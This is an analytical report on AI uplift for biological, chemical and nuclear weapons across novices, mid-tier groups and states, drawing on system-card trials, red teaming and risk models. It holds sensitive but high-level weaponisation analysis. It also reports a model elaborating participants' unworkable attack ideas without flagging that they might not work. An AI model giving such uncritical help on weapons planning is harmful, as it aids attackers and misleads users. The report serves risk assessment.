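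Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In two of the trials, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a particular virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme with 18 critical points, and a mistake at any one of these would make the whole procedure fail.

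Participants using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In the later trial of Claude Mythos Preview, participants reportedly averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, where 1 is a perfect score. Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than the control group's.

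The two ratios depend on different control groups, one of 11 people and one of six, so the lower second ratio, about 1.7, doesn't mean that the newer model helped less. People with Mythos Preview also made fewer critical mistakes.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
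| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on its own | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The second row shows how noisy these averages are. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet the people using it made more critical mistakes. They had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four, which may have contributed. A few weak participants can also shift the average in a group of ten.

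Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. The scores measure the quality of a document. As with the novices' plans, a better score may not mean a better chance of success, because a protocol with four critical failures is as unworkable as one with six. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic notes is difficult for experts too.

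The last row fits poorly with the view that skill and AI complement each other. The model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist, so the biologists' training added nothing that the graders could detect. Five runs are too few to rule out a modest contribution. A written task also gives people little chance to use their practical experience, because they have no puzzling experimental results to interpret.

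In a separate trial, ten biologists with similar backgrounds used Mythos Preview to plan how someone might create a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out that it might not work.

Specialists with backgrounds in fields such as virology and biosecurity did better in Anthropic's red teaming, an exercise in which experts deliberately probe a model for dangerous capabilities. The plans they developed with the model were largely feasible. But Anthropic assumes that experts could find credible plans without AI, so the feasibility of these plans is weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic relies mainly on how much the experts thought the model had helped.

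### Does AI help most where people know least?

The specialists rated that help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the grade for insights that few experts could provide.

Several of the experts independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least", which sounds like substitution. But one cautioned Anthropic that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognise errors outside one's own field. A biologist, for example, may think they have learned a lot about logistics from an answer that a logistics expert would reject.

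Two months later, Anthropic reported something closer to the opposite in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. In its chemistry tests, the model helped people more if they had more scientific expertise and were better at getting good work out of it. Specialists in chemical defence rated its help at or near the level of a human specialist. In a separate exercise, the uplift was mostly moderate for chemists with doctorates but no background in chemical defence. The seven who had the model did better than the three who had only the internet, but three people make a very small control group.

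These findings could both be true. People may feel the largest improvement in subjects they barely know, because they start from so little, while the best finished work still comes from people who can steer and correct the model. But in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that getting the most scientific help from its models remained error-prone even for expert researchers with plenty of experience using them.

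The most direct comparison of specialists with other trained people comes from a defensive exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models, and asked each pair to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

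Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but with only six pairs, there is a serious possibility that the result was luck. If generalist and specialist pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. They could easily do so sometimes even if the specialists were slightly better.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 for a system card published in September 2026, this time with two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from spotting technical details, including a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

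Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1 on weapons-related work. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic's own science fellows also took part for the first time. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. Reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible.

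The two rice exercises suggest that, with AI, people with general scientific training can now do some of a specialist's written work. They don't show that AI can replace the general training, because every generalist had a doctorate. They also can't measure uplift, because no pair worked without AI. Graders in the first exercise estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, and seven of the nine participants in the second said they could not have completed the task without the model. These are opinions, but they differ greatly from the result of the GPT-4 trial, in which AI saved no measurable time.

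### The missing trials

Few companies do this kind of testing. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and credits only Anthropic with such a trial, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study eighteen months earlier. Anthropic doesn't run one for every model. It tested Claude Opus 5 without human participants, explaining in the model's card that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Mythos 5.

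Anthropic's tests that do involve people use few of them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the company's chemical and biological (CB) tests, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the scarcest specialists. But the reviewers object that the conclusion rests mostly on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. Having so few raters matters because experts can disagree sharply. By Anthropic's account, two of the three chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

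There is even less evidence about laboratory work. As of May 2026, there was apparently no published trial of how much AI helps trained people with physical experiments. The randomised laboratory trial in Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review is the one with 153 novices. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that supported junior researchers in successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that people with some training can turn AI advice into working experiments, but not how well they would have done without it.

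Trained people should have their greatest advantage over novices in acting on good advice. A biologist who gets a flawed protocol can try it, see it fail and ask a better question the next day. A trial that ends when the participant hands in a document doesn't measure this, so written trials may underestimate how much AI helps trained people. They could also overestimate it if the remaining mistakes are ones only a specialist could find.

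There is almost as little evidence on groups. RAND's exercise used teams, but the models it tested are now long out of date. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 included five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of a weapons effort, and the least in acquisition and production. All of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no teams working without AI, so it can't tell how much the model added to what three people with different skills could have done on their own.

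Testing whether AI helps teams more than individuals would require four sets of participants working on the same task: individuals and teams, each with and without AI. The extra benefit to teams would be the change AI makes to their average score minus the change it makes to individuals' average score. OpenAI's trial estimated the change for individuals and RAND's exercise estimated it for teams, but they used different tasks, scoring and access to models, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless.

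AI could help a team less than it helps one person working alone, because team members already share knowledge and correct each other's mistakes, so they perform better without AI. But a team drawn from several fields can also check more of a model's answers than any one member could, which improves its performance with AI. No published trial has measured which effect is larger.

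## Why might mid-tier groups gain the most?

The case that mid-tier groups gain the most rests mostly on reasoning, because no published trial has tested whether AI helps teams more than individuals. An attacker has to get every step right, and AI mostly helps with the steps that depend on knowledge and planning. Novices who get that help still fail at the physical steps, while states could already manage the knowledge steps. Mid-tier groups should gain most because they still have a lot to learn and can do enough of the physical work to use what they learn.

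Bajema and Zarka reached this conclusion for biological and chemical weapons, at least in their study's list of trends, and the experts behind Shanghai AI Lab's table expected something similar. Each premise has its own supporters, and the evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that an attacker has to complete every step. The experts Luca Righetti interviewed for GovAI said that no single technical step would stop every attempt, and that removing one would not make success certain. Many of them compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but stop most things when stacked. Removing two obstacles together can help an attacker more than the sum of what removing each one alone would do.

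LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the next two premises in *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, a report by the research organisation MITRE for the US intelligence community. They thought that chatbots were no more useful than web searches in some circumstances, and that specialised biological tools could do more, but only for people able to use them. Their advice to repeat the analysis at least once a year was sensible, because AI agents can now write code for laboratory robots, which makes the line between knowledge and physical work less clear than in early 2024.

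LaLonde and colleagues judged that AI was "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor". The 2025 laboratory trial supports this judgement for the models it tested, although SecureBio's scientists think a beginner can learn the basic skills in weeks or months. But LaLonde and colleagues expected the lack of hands-on knowledge, materials and equipment to hinder most organisations, not only beginners. If they are right, the reason for expecting novices to gain little from AI also applies to many groups.

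States seem to have little to learn from AI about existing methods, since the Soviet and American programmes had more trouble with organisation than with basic science. But if AI can help develop methods beyond these, even the best state programme would have something new to learn.

The argument also depends on mid-tier groups being reasonably good at physical work. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with bacteria casts doubt on this. GovAI cites a database of attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in which individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%). Subtracting them from the totals leaves a success rate of 48% for everyone else. For biological weapons alone, however, individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts and everyone else in 16 of 82, about 20% in both cases.

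Groups seem to have had an advantage overall, but not in biology. The numbers for biology are small, and GovAI warns that such databases probably miss many failures. Still, the numbers don't support the idea that a group is much better than one person at the practical side of biology.

### A worked example

Suppose a project has two knowledge steps and two physical steps, and AI helps only with the first two. The probabilities here are invented. Without AI, a novice has a 0.1 chance of completing each knowledge step and a 0.02 chance of completing each physical step, so the chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004%.

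| | Each knowledge step, without and with AI | Each physical step | Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0004% | 0.0144% | 36 times | 0.014 points |
| Mid-tier group | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.6% | 10.2% | 4 times | 7.7 points |
| State programme | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.9 | 73.1% | 77.8% | 1.06 times | 4.7 points |

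Novices gain by far the most as a ratio, but mid-tier groups gain the most in percentage points. The percentage-point gain depends on K, the chance of passing both knowledge steps, and P, the chance of passing both physical steps. If AI raises K from K₀ to K₁ without changing P, that gain is P × (K₁ − K₀).

The novice's K rises by 0.35, but its P is only 0.0004, so almost all of the new knowledge is wasted. The state's P is 0.81, but its K rises by only 0.06 because it was already close to 1. The group's K rises by 0.48 and its P is 0.16. Multiplying the rise in K by P gives about 0.077 for the group, 0.049 for the state and 0.00014 for the novice.

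This ranking depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the state's chance of success at each knowledge step without AI were 0.93 instead of 0.95, AI would help it about as much as the group. At 0.9, the state would gain 12.2 percentage points, far more than the group. The group would also lose its lead if its chance of success at each physical step were 0.1, which may be too high for Aum's work with bacteria. It would then gain only half a percentage point.

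The example also leaves out the tier between groups and advanced states. Suppose a well-resourced organisation has a 0.7 chance at each physical step, and AI raises its chance at each knowledge step from 0.7 to 0.9. Its overall chance of success would rise by 15.7 percentage points, twice the mid-tier group's gain. The gain is larger for actors that can already do the physical work but still have a lot to learn. Such an actor could easily be a less capable state's programme rather than a group with a rented laboratory.

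### How many novices equal one group?

In the table, AI raises the group's chance of success in a single attempt by 7.68 percentage points and the novice's by 0.014. AI would add as many expected successes among novices as among groups only if about 550 novices made an attempt for every group that did.

That number depends heavily on the premise about physical skill. If AI also raised a novice's chance at each physical step from 0.02 to 0.1, the novice would still usually fail each step, but would be 25 times as likely to pass both. A novice's overall chance with AI would then be 0.36%, and about 21 attempting novices would match one group.

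The ratio of individuals to groups in recorded attempts is far below 550 to 1. In the database that GovAI cites, individuals made only 48 of the 130 attempts to get biological weapons. Many attempts are never recorded, though. Public sources suggest about one ricin case in the United States every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually had the intention, over 30 times as many.

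If the database missed 29 of every 30 attempts by individuals and no others, the true ratio would be about 18 attempts by individuals for every attempt by anyone else. This estimate is crude, because ricin is unusually easy to attempt and not every individual is a novice. But the ratio is far below 550, so groups would account for most of the added successes if AI helped novices only with knowledge. It is also close to 21, so the two totals would be about equal if AI gave novices modest practical help as well.

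### People who pass one step tend to pass the next

Multiplying the four chances together assumes that the steps are independent, but people differ in ability. Someone who succeeds at one difficult laboratory task is more likely than average to succeed at the next. GovAI compares this to a surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake. The surgeon is probably good, so the eleventh operation is safer than average.

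In the 2025 laboratory trial, multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks suggests that about 1.2% would complete all three, but 6.6% did. The same calculation gives 2.0% for the group with AI, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The successes were concentrated among the same few people.

In an extreme version of the worked example, two novices in every hundred can do all the physical work and the other 98 can do none of it. The success rate at each physical step is still 2%, but the chance of passing both is 2% instead of 0.04%. If groups vary in the same all-or-nothing way, 40% of them pass both physical steps instead of 16%. It then takes only 27 novices making an attempt to match one group, compared with 550 before. Reality is somewhere between the two versions, so treating the steps as independent makes novices look less dangerous than they are.

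Knowledge and physical work also overlap, because good advice about a failed experiment can save weeks of repeating it. Saving time matters because most would-be attackers give up. GovAI estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that roughly half drop out each time the required time doubles. Of those who put in at least one month, about a third would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

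The surveyed experts thought that a science graduate's chance of making a virus rises from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. When GovAI combines these success rates with the dropout rates, 63% of the expected successes come from people who work for at least a year. AI would therefore change the total much only if it helped novices succeed within three to six months, when many more of them are still trying. Groups may be better at keeping a project going because they can replace a member who loses interest. Aum pursued biological weapons for about three years, though GovAI makes no estimate for groups.

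### Longer and shorter chains

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their risk chain model, an actor must pass a series of independent steps to get from intent to a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors almost always fail, very powerful ones almost always pass, and extra power makes the most difference to those in between. The model also assumes that power follows a power law, so the number of actors falls steeply as power rises.

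Suppose n(x) actors have power x and each must pass N steps, with a chance s(x) of passing each one. The expected number of successes at that level of power is then n(x) × s(x)ᴺ. As power rises, there are fewer actors, but each is more likely to pass every step. Which effect matters more depends on the number of steps.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 weak actors with a 0.3 chance of success at each step, 30 middling actors with a 0.7 chance, and one powerful actor with a 0.95 chance.

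| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Middling actors | Powerful actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 14.7 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The single powerful actor is the most likely source of an attack when the attack takes twelve steps, the middling actors when it takes five, and the weak actors when it takes two. Removing a step multiplies a weak actor's chance of success by 3.3, because weak actors fail each step so often, but raises the powerful actor's chance by only 5%.

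The model in *Who Should We Fear More* gives a similar result. If an event occurs, the culprit is expected to be a highly powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones.

AI shortens the chain whenever it makes a step so easy that nearly everyone passes it. Making the knowledge steps easier may move the greatest risk from states to groups, as happens in the table between twelve steps and five. But if AI or automation then removes some of the physical steps, the greatest risk would move again, to novices, so mid-tier groups could be the ones who gain the most for only a few years.

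The number of steps, N, is also partly arbitrary. An analyst can count growing bacteria as one step or six, and a model that treats all steps as equally difficult will give different answers for the same work. It is safer to use the model to explore what happens when a particular obstacle disappears than to estimate a tier's share of the risk.

### What if one step is much harder than the rest?

Steps are rarely equally difficult. Sandberg and Nelson found that when difficulty varies, the hardest step does most to limit actors.

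Michael Montague, whose low estimate of the number of capable Americans came up earlier, thinks there is one such step. His paper, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, is about agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Such an agent has to spread by itself, and he argues that it also has to be new, because health authorities would recognise a known disease and have some idea how to respond. But how well a new agent spreads depends mostly on the world it enters, including people's immune systems and behaviour, and only a little on its design. Nobody can calculate its spread from the design alone, however intelligent they or their computers are. They have to test it under realistic conditions, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide.

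Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only a highly resourced actor working deliberately could develop such an agent. Governments should therefore focus less on controlling what huge numbers of people can buy or do, and more on detecting the few large programmes that could succeed.

If he is right, mid-tier groups gain almost nothing from AI for this purpose. Suppose the worked example had a fifth step that a group passes one time in a thousand and a state one time in five. The group's absolute uplift would fall from 7.7 points to less than 0.01, while the state's would fall from 4.7 to 0.9, over a hundred times the group's.

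But Montague's multiples come from a theoretical model based on general properties of living things, which he says he is building because the empirical data don't exist. His conclusion also applies only to catastrophic and novel agents. GovAI, by contrast, looks at known viruses and counts anything above 10,000 deaths as an epidemic. Righetti gives a successful release a 20% chance of reaching that level. A group that wants to kill dozens of people with a chemical or a non-contagious agent doesn't face Montague's step.

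Montague also claims to overturn the 2020 model, which he says found that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger. According to the 2020 paper's abstract, nearly the opposite is true for long chains. His idea of a single dominant obstacle fits quite well with the finding that the hardest step limits everyone, and he mainly adds a claim about which step is hardest.

### Righetti's estimate

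GovAI's report uses a similar chain to estimate an annual risk. It covers attacks by one to five people working for neither a terrorist organisation nor a state, so it leaves out most mid-tier groups. Righetti starts with the number of people who could afford to try and multiplies it by three shares: those who could make a virus, those among them who could also get materials, avoid the police and carry out the attack, and those who would try in a given year. Two more factors are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

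He estimates that, without further help from AI, there is a 0.15% chance each year (about one in 670) that such an attacker causes an epidemic, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. This averages about 2,000 deaths a year, counting the years without an epidemic.

He then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a trial shows that it enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a flu virus in a laboratory. In the second, people with the same education use it to write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the annual chance would rise to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) and expected deaths to 14,000 a year.

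The table shows what he assumes for each type of person. Where a cell has two figures, the second is with AI. The last row is the product of the other rows, rounded to the nearest 5%.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
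| Could then manage the rest of the attack | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Share of expected attacks | 75%, 20% | 20%, 60% | 5%, 20% |

(GovAI's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed. Some of the figures also vary slightly between its tables.)

Without AI, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks, even though the other two categories outnumber them by more than a thousand to one. With AI, the biologists' share falls to a fifth. Each biologist gains more than each science graduate, 20 percentage points compared with 10, but there are so many more graduates and other people that AI adds about seven times as many expected attacks from those two groups as from biologists.

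GovAI assumes the large gain for novices in order to see what would follow from it, so the estimate shouldn't be taken as evidence that AI is dangerous mainly in the hands of novices. The 2025 trial did not find a gain of that size. If AI doubled only the biologists' success rate, the same arithmetic would raise the annual risk from about 0.16% to 0.28%. Most of the increase in Righetti's estimate therefore comes from assuming a large gain for novices, a premise that supporters of the mid-tier argument reject.

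Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave their own. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These results are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers used his model and had seen his figures, so their estimates are not a fully independent check.

GovAI also considers an AI system that helps identify more dangerous viruses. In this scenario, the number of capable people stays the same, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to about 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people. A model that counts only successes would not account for the higher death toll per epidemic.

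### What a larger group of forecasters thought

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it was higher for scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities.

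| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include measures to stop users getting round a model's refusals, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders. The experts expected these safeguards to undo most of the increase.

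The middle two rows are hard to reconcile. If AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus, the main technical barrier for novices would be mostly gone, and the danger should be much greater than if AI had only done well on a written test. Yet respondents' median estimate was slightly lower. Some respondents may have read the test result as a sign of much broader ability. Or, like most people, they may struggle to give consistent answers about very small probabilities.

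Most of the experts expected AI to match the best team after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would now put the annual risk at 1.5%. However, forecasters in the later survey expected AI to help novices much more in the laboratory than it did, so they may also have overestimated how much a high test score matters in the real world.

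Neither estimate tests the claim about mid-tier groups. GovAI's excludes most of them, and the survey covered epidemics caused by anyone, with no separate figure for each tier. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a complaint about this gap from Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 risk chain paper. They say AI companies concentrate on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and give far less attention to groups and states.

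### Plenty of skill, very few attacks

So far the comparison has mostly covered who could succeed rather than who would try. *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, draws on a database that listed 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017. That is more than Batalis's count of actual attacks, presumably because the database includes plots that never led to an attack.

Righetti, writing for GovAI, estimates that 0.3 in every million laboratory biologists would seriously try to cause an epidemic in a given year. He bases this partly on past cases in which terrorists might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one, and partly on rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. He calls the rate especially hard to estimate, and the top of his range is a hundred times the bottom. He thinks roughly 30,000 biologists could make a virus. At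 his estimated rate, they would make one serious attempt about every 110 years, so it is not surprising that thousands of people have the skill and nobody uses it.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead argues that attacks have been rare mostly because the technology is difficult, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, most of the future risk comes from poorly resourced actors.

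The good behaviour of biologists can't settle this disagreement. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause an epidemic if they could. We should expect 0.15 such people among 150,000 laboratory biologists, so probably none, and 220 among the 220 million other people in Righetti's model. We would see the same peaceful record among biologists whether or not those 220 people existed. The record shows that the wish to cause an epidemic is rare, but it is poor evidence that giving everyone the skill would be safe.

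Intent also depends partly on ability. Few people will spend a year on a project with a 1% chance of success, but more might spend three months on one with a 20% chance. To account for this, GovAI assumes that capable AI doubles the rate at which people without doctorates try. The doubling is a guess, but probably a better one than assuming that intent stays the same.

The case for mid-tier groups is weaker for contagious diseases, because most organised groups have less reason to use them. An outbreak could kill their own members, supporters or the population they claim to represent. GovAI notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Someone acting alone has fewer people to protect and may care less about who dies. Apocalyptic cults are an exception, but they are rare. If AI helps mid-tier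 groups most, the most likely result may be a more competent chemical attack rather than a pandemic.

Groups are also easier to catch. In one study that GovAI cites, lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days from first preparations to arrest, compared with 370 days for members of terrorist groups. About 80% of the lone attackers remained free for more than a year, compared with half of the groups. Righetti cautions that it is unclear how much illegal work they were doing in that time. If the same proportions applied to a year-long weapons project, it would take about 340 attempting novices to match one group in the worked example, instead of 550.

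## What do state programmes gain?

The argument that AI helps mid-tier groups most depends on the assumption that advanced states have little to learn from it, because they already employ experts who know the existing methods. In the worked example, AI raised the state's chance of success by less than five percentage points.

That gain looks small partly because the example measures only the chance of success. A programme that already has a 95% chance of producing a weapon can gain at most five percentage points, however good AI becomes. AI could still help it finish sooner, spend less, stay hidden for longer or build a better weapon.

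Experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed for the VCDNP study thought that states with strong technical expertise and plenty of resources stand to gain the most from AI.

### Why capable states might gain most

A capable state can adapt a general AI model or build its own. The simplest way to adapt one is to connect it to a private collection of documents, which the software searches before it answers. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples from one field, takes more work. The more ambitious options need more computing power, better data and more specialists, and Bajema and Zarka expect many actors to be unable to meet these requirements.

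For a state programme, private data may matter more than the model. Public chatbots help least with weaponisation, because so little about it is public. A state that once had a weapons programme may have decades of test results in its archives, and a model trained on them might help with weaponisation. The archives would still lack whatever the original staff never wrote down, which was a serious problem at Stepnogorsk. Some developers of biological design tools leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Chan and colleagues conclude that this safeguard is not enough on its own, and it probably hinders a state with its own data least.

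States can also check a model's output. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model tended to produce over-complicated designs and over-optimistic plans, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work. A small group would have the same problem, even if the designs looked plausible. A state with laboratories and a test site could try several designs and discard the ones that failed.

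Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They think states may get less relative uplift than other actors because their baseline is so high, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines them with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. Like the VCDNP interviewees, they reason from the resources states have, because nobody has published measurements of AI's effect on a state programme.

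The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because the established powers have already refined their designs. Bajema and Zarka suggest that these states could use AI to predict when ageing parts will fail, or to run simulations that replace some physical tests. Several are already trying out or using AI in early warning and targeting, the study's clearest example of states using AI in this field today. The danger there is that a government misjudges a crisis, rather than that more countries get weapons.

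### Speed and cost

The best public evidence on speed comes from Anthropic's first rice exercise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but the pairs finished them in two with it. If the graders were right, AI made the work about 36 times as fast.

A whole programme would speed up much less, because AI mainly speeds up desk work. If a programme takes T years, a share w of that time is desk work, and AI makes the desk work k times as fast, the new length is T × (1 − w + w/k). With k at 36, an eight-year programme, about as long as Iraq needed after its restart, would still take 6.4 years if a fifth of the time were desk work. If half were desk work, it would take 4.1 years, and even an infinitely fast model couldn't bring it below four.

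AI might also save some physical work by ruling out bad designs in simulation. For nuclear programmes, Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI could help engineers optimise enrichment and find faults in it, though poor data and the complexity of the process would limit how much it helps. They expected robots and 3D printing to help a little in making the non-nuclear parts. Bajema and Zarka don't think AI significantly reduces the overall cost of a nuclear weapons programme.

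An advanced state is probably limited less by money than by the time of its few best scientists. AI could plausibly help here, since Anthropic's reviewers described Mythos 5 as a force multiplier for the speed and breadth of expert research. But the figure of 72.5 days is the graders' opinion about a written plan for protecting a crop. The calculation above depends most on how a secret weapons programme divides its time between desk work and laboratory work, which outsiders don't know.

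### Concealment

Purchases, buildings, waste, staff or tests can reveal a weapons programme. Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI, combined with robots and 3D printing, could let a nuclear programme make components in less space and with fewer people, and so help it avoid detection. They also list less detectable waste among the economic reasons for adopting these technologies.

A shorter programme is also easier to hide, because other governments have less time to find it. If they have the same chance d of discovering it each year, the chance that it stays hidden for T years is (1 − d)ᵀ. The table applies this formula to the eight-year programme, with invented values for d.

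| | Length | Stays hidden if d is 10% | Stays hidden if d is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 years | 43% | 66% |
| With AI, one-fifth desk work | 6.4 years | 51% | 72% |
| With AI, half desk work | 4.1 years | 65% | 81% |

Halving the yearly chance of discovery helps a state avoid detection about as much as halving the length of the programme, but it isn't clear that AI would lower that chance. A custom model needs programmers, computers and a large digital collection of secret documents, all of which the state would also have to hide. Bajema and Zarka note that digitising nuclear secrets makes them easier to steal. They also want inspectors to use AI for monitoring and for spotting suspicious purchases, so detection could improve too.

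How much AI can help a state hide a weapons programme depends on the weapon. Even with AI, a nuclear programme still needs an enrichment plant or a reactor, which are the hardest parts to hide. Biological programmes were already easier to conceal, since much of the equipment has civilian uses. The Soviet Union kept much of its vast biological weapons programme secret without AI.

States may also want to hide who carried out an attack. Bajema and Zarka describe a shift in biological weapons from battlefield use towards assassination, economic disruption and protecting a regime, often by covert or deniable means. AI-generated disinformation could make it harder to tell who was responsible for an outbreak, or even whether it was deliberate.

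Nearly all the public evidence on using AI for concealment is expert opinion. A programme that used AI to hide successfully would leave no public record, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Some of the government advisers in the VCDNP study may have seen secret evidence, but readers can't check it.

### New capabilities

Anthropic and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics used unpublished data in two tests of how well Anthropic's models handle unfamiliar biology. In one, the model received RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

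On average, Mythos 5 beat at least three-quarters of the human participants at design and nine-tenths at prediction. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person had. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, and the model had about two. In a second version, the model had a day, along with reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by another model. It improved on most measures.

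That improvement matters for states because a programme with laboratories could generate its own results and feed them back to the model. But the task involved only one measured property of a molecule. Anthropic treats success on it as an early sign of the ability to design new biological sequences, but says it is not sufficient evidence.

The model was weaker at coming up with ideas. Anthropic's reviewers found that it reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely suggested anything they considered new. When it did go further, people needed expertise to separate the promising ideas from speculation. This again favours states, which already have such experts.

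Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, both known and new, within hours. Turning a candidate into a weapon would take much more work, and Bajema and Zarka expect AI to improve known classes of chemical agent rather than create fundamentally new ones.

Published research mostly shows what civilian scientists can do with public data and harmless materials. A state that has secret data and no interest in publishing might be ahead of that research, or might not have tried similar work. Richard Moulange's worry that AI could help even a state as expert as Russia is therefore hard to confirm or dismiss from public evidence.

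### Why a state might not bother

Existing weapons may already do what a government wants. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees complained that analysts expect too much novelty from hostile actors, when many states stick to methods they know. A new agent designed with AI would need years of testing and might still be worse than an old one.

Large organisations also struggle to use AI well. The people who can build an advanced model rarely work in the same team as the chemists, biologists or nuclear engineers who would use it. Bajema and Zarka think bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination between these fields could slow or derail an ambitious project.

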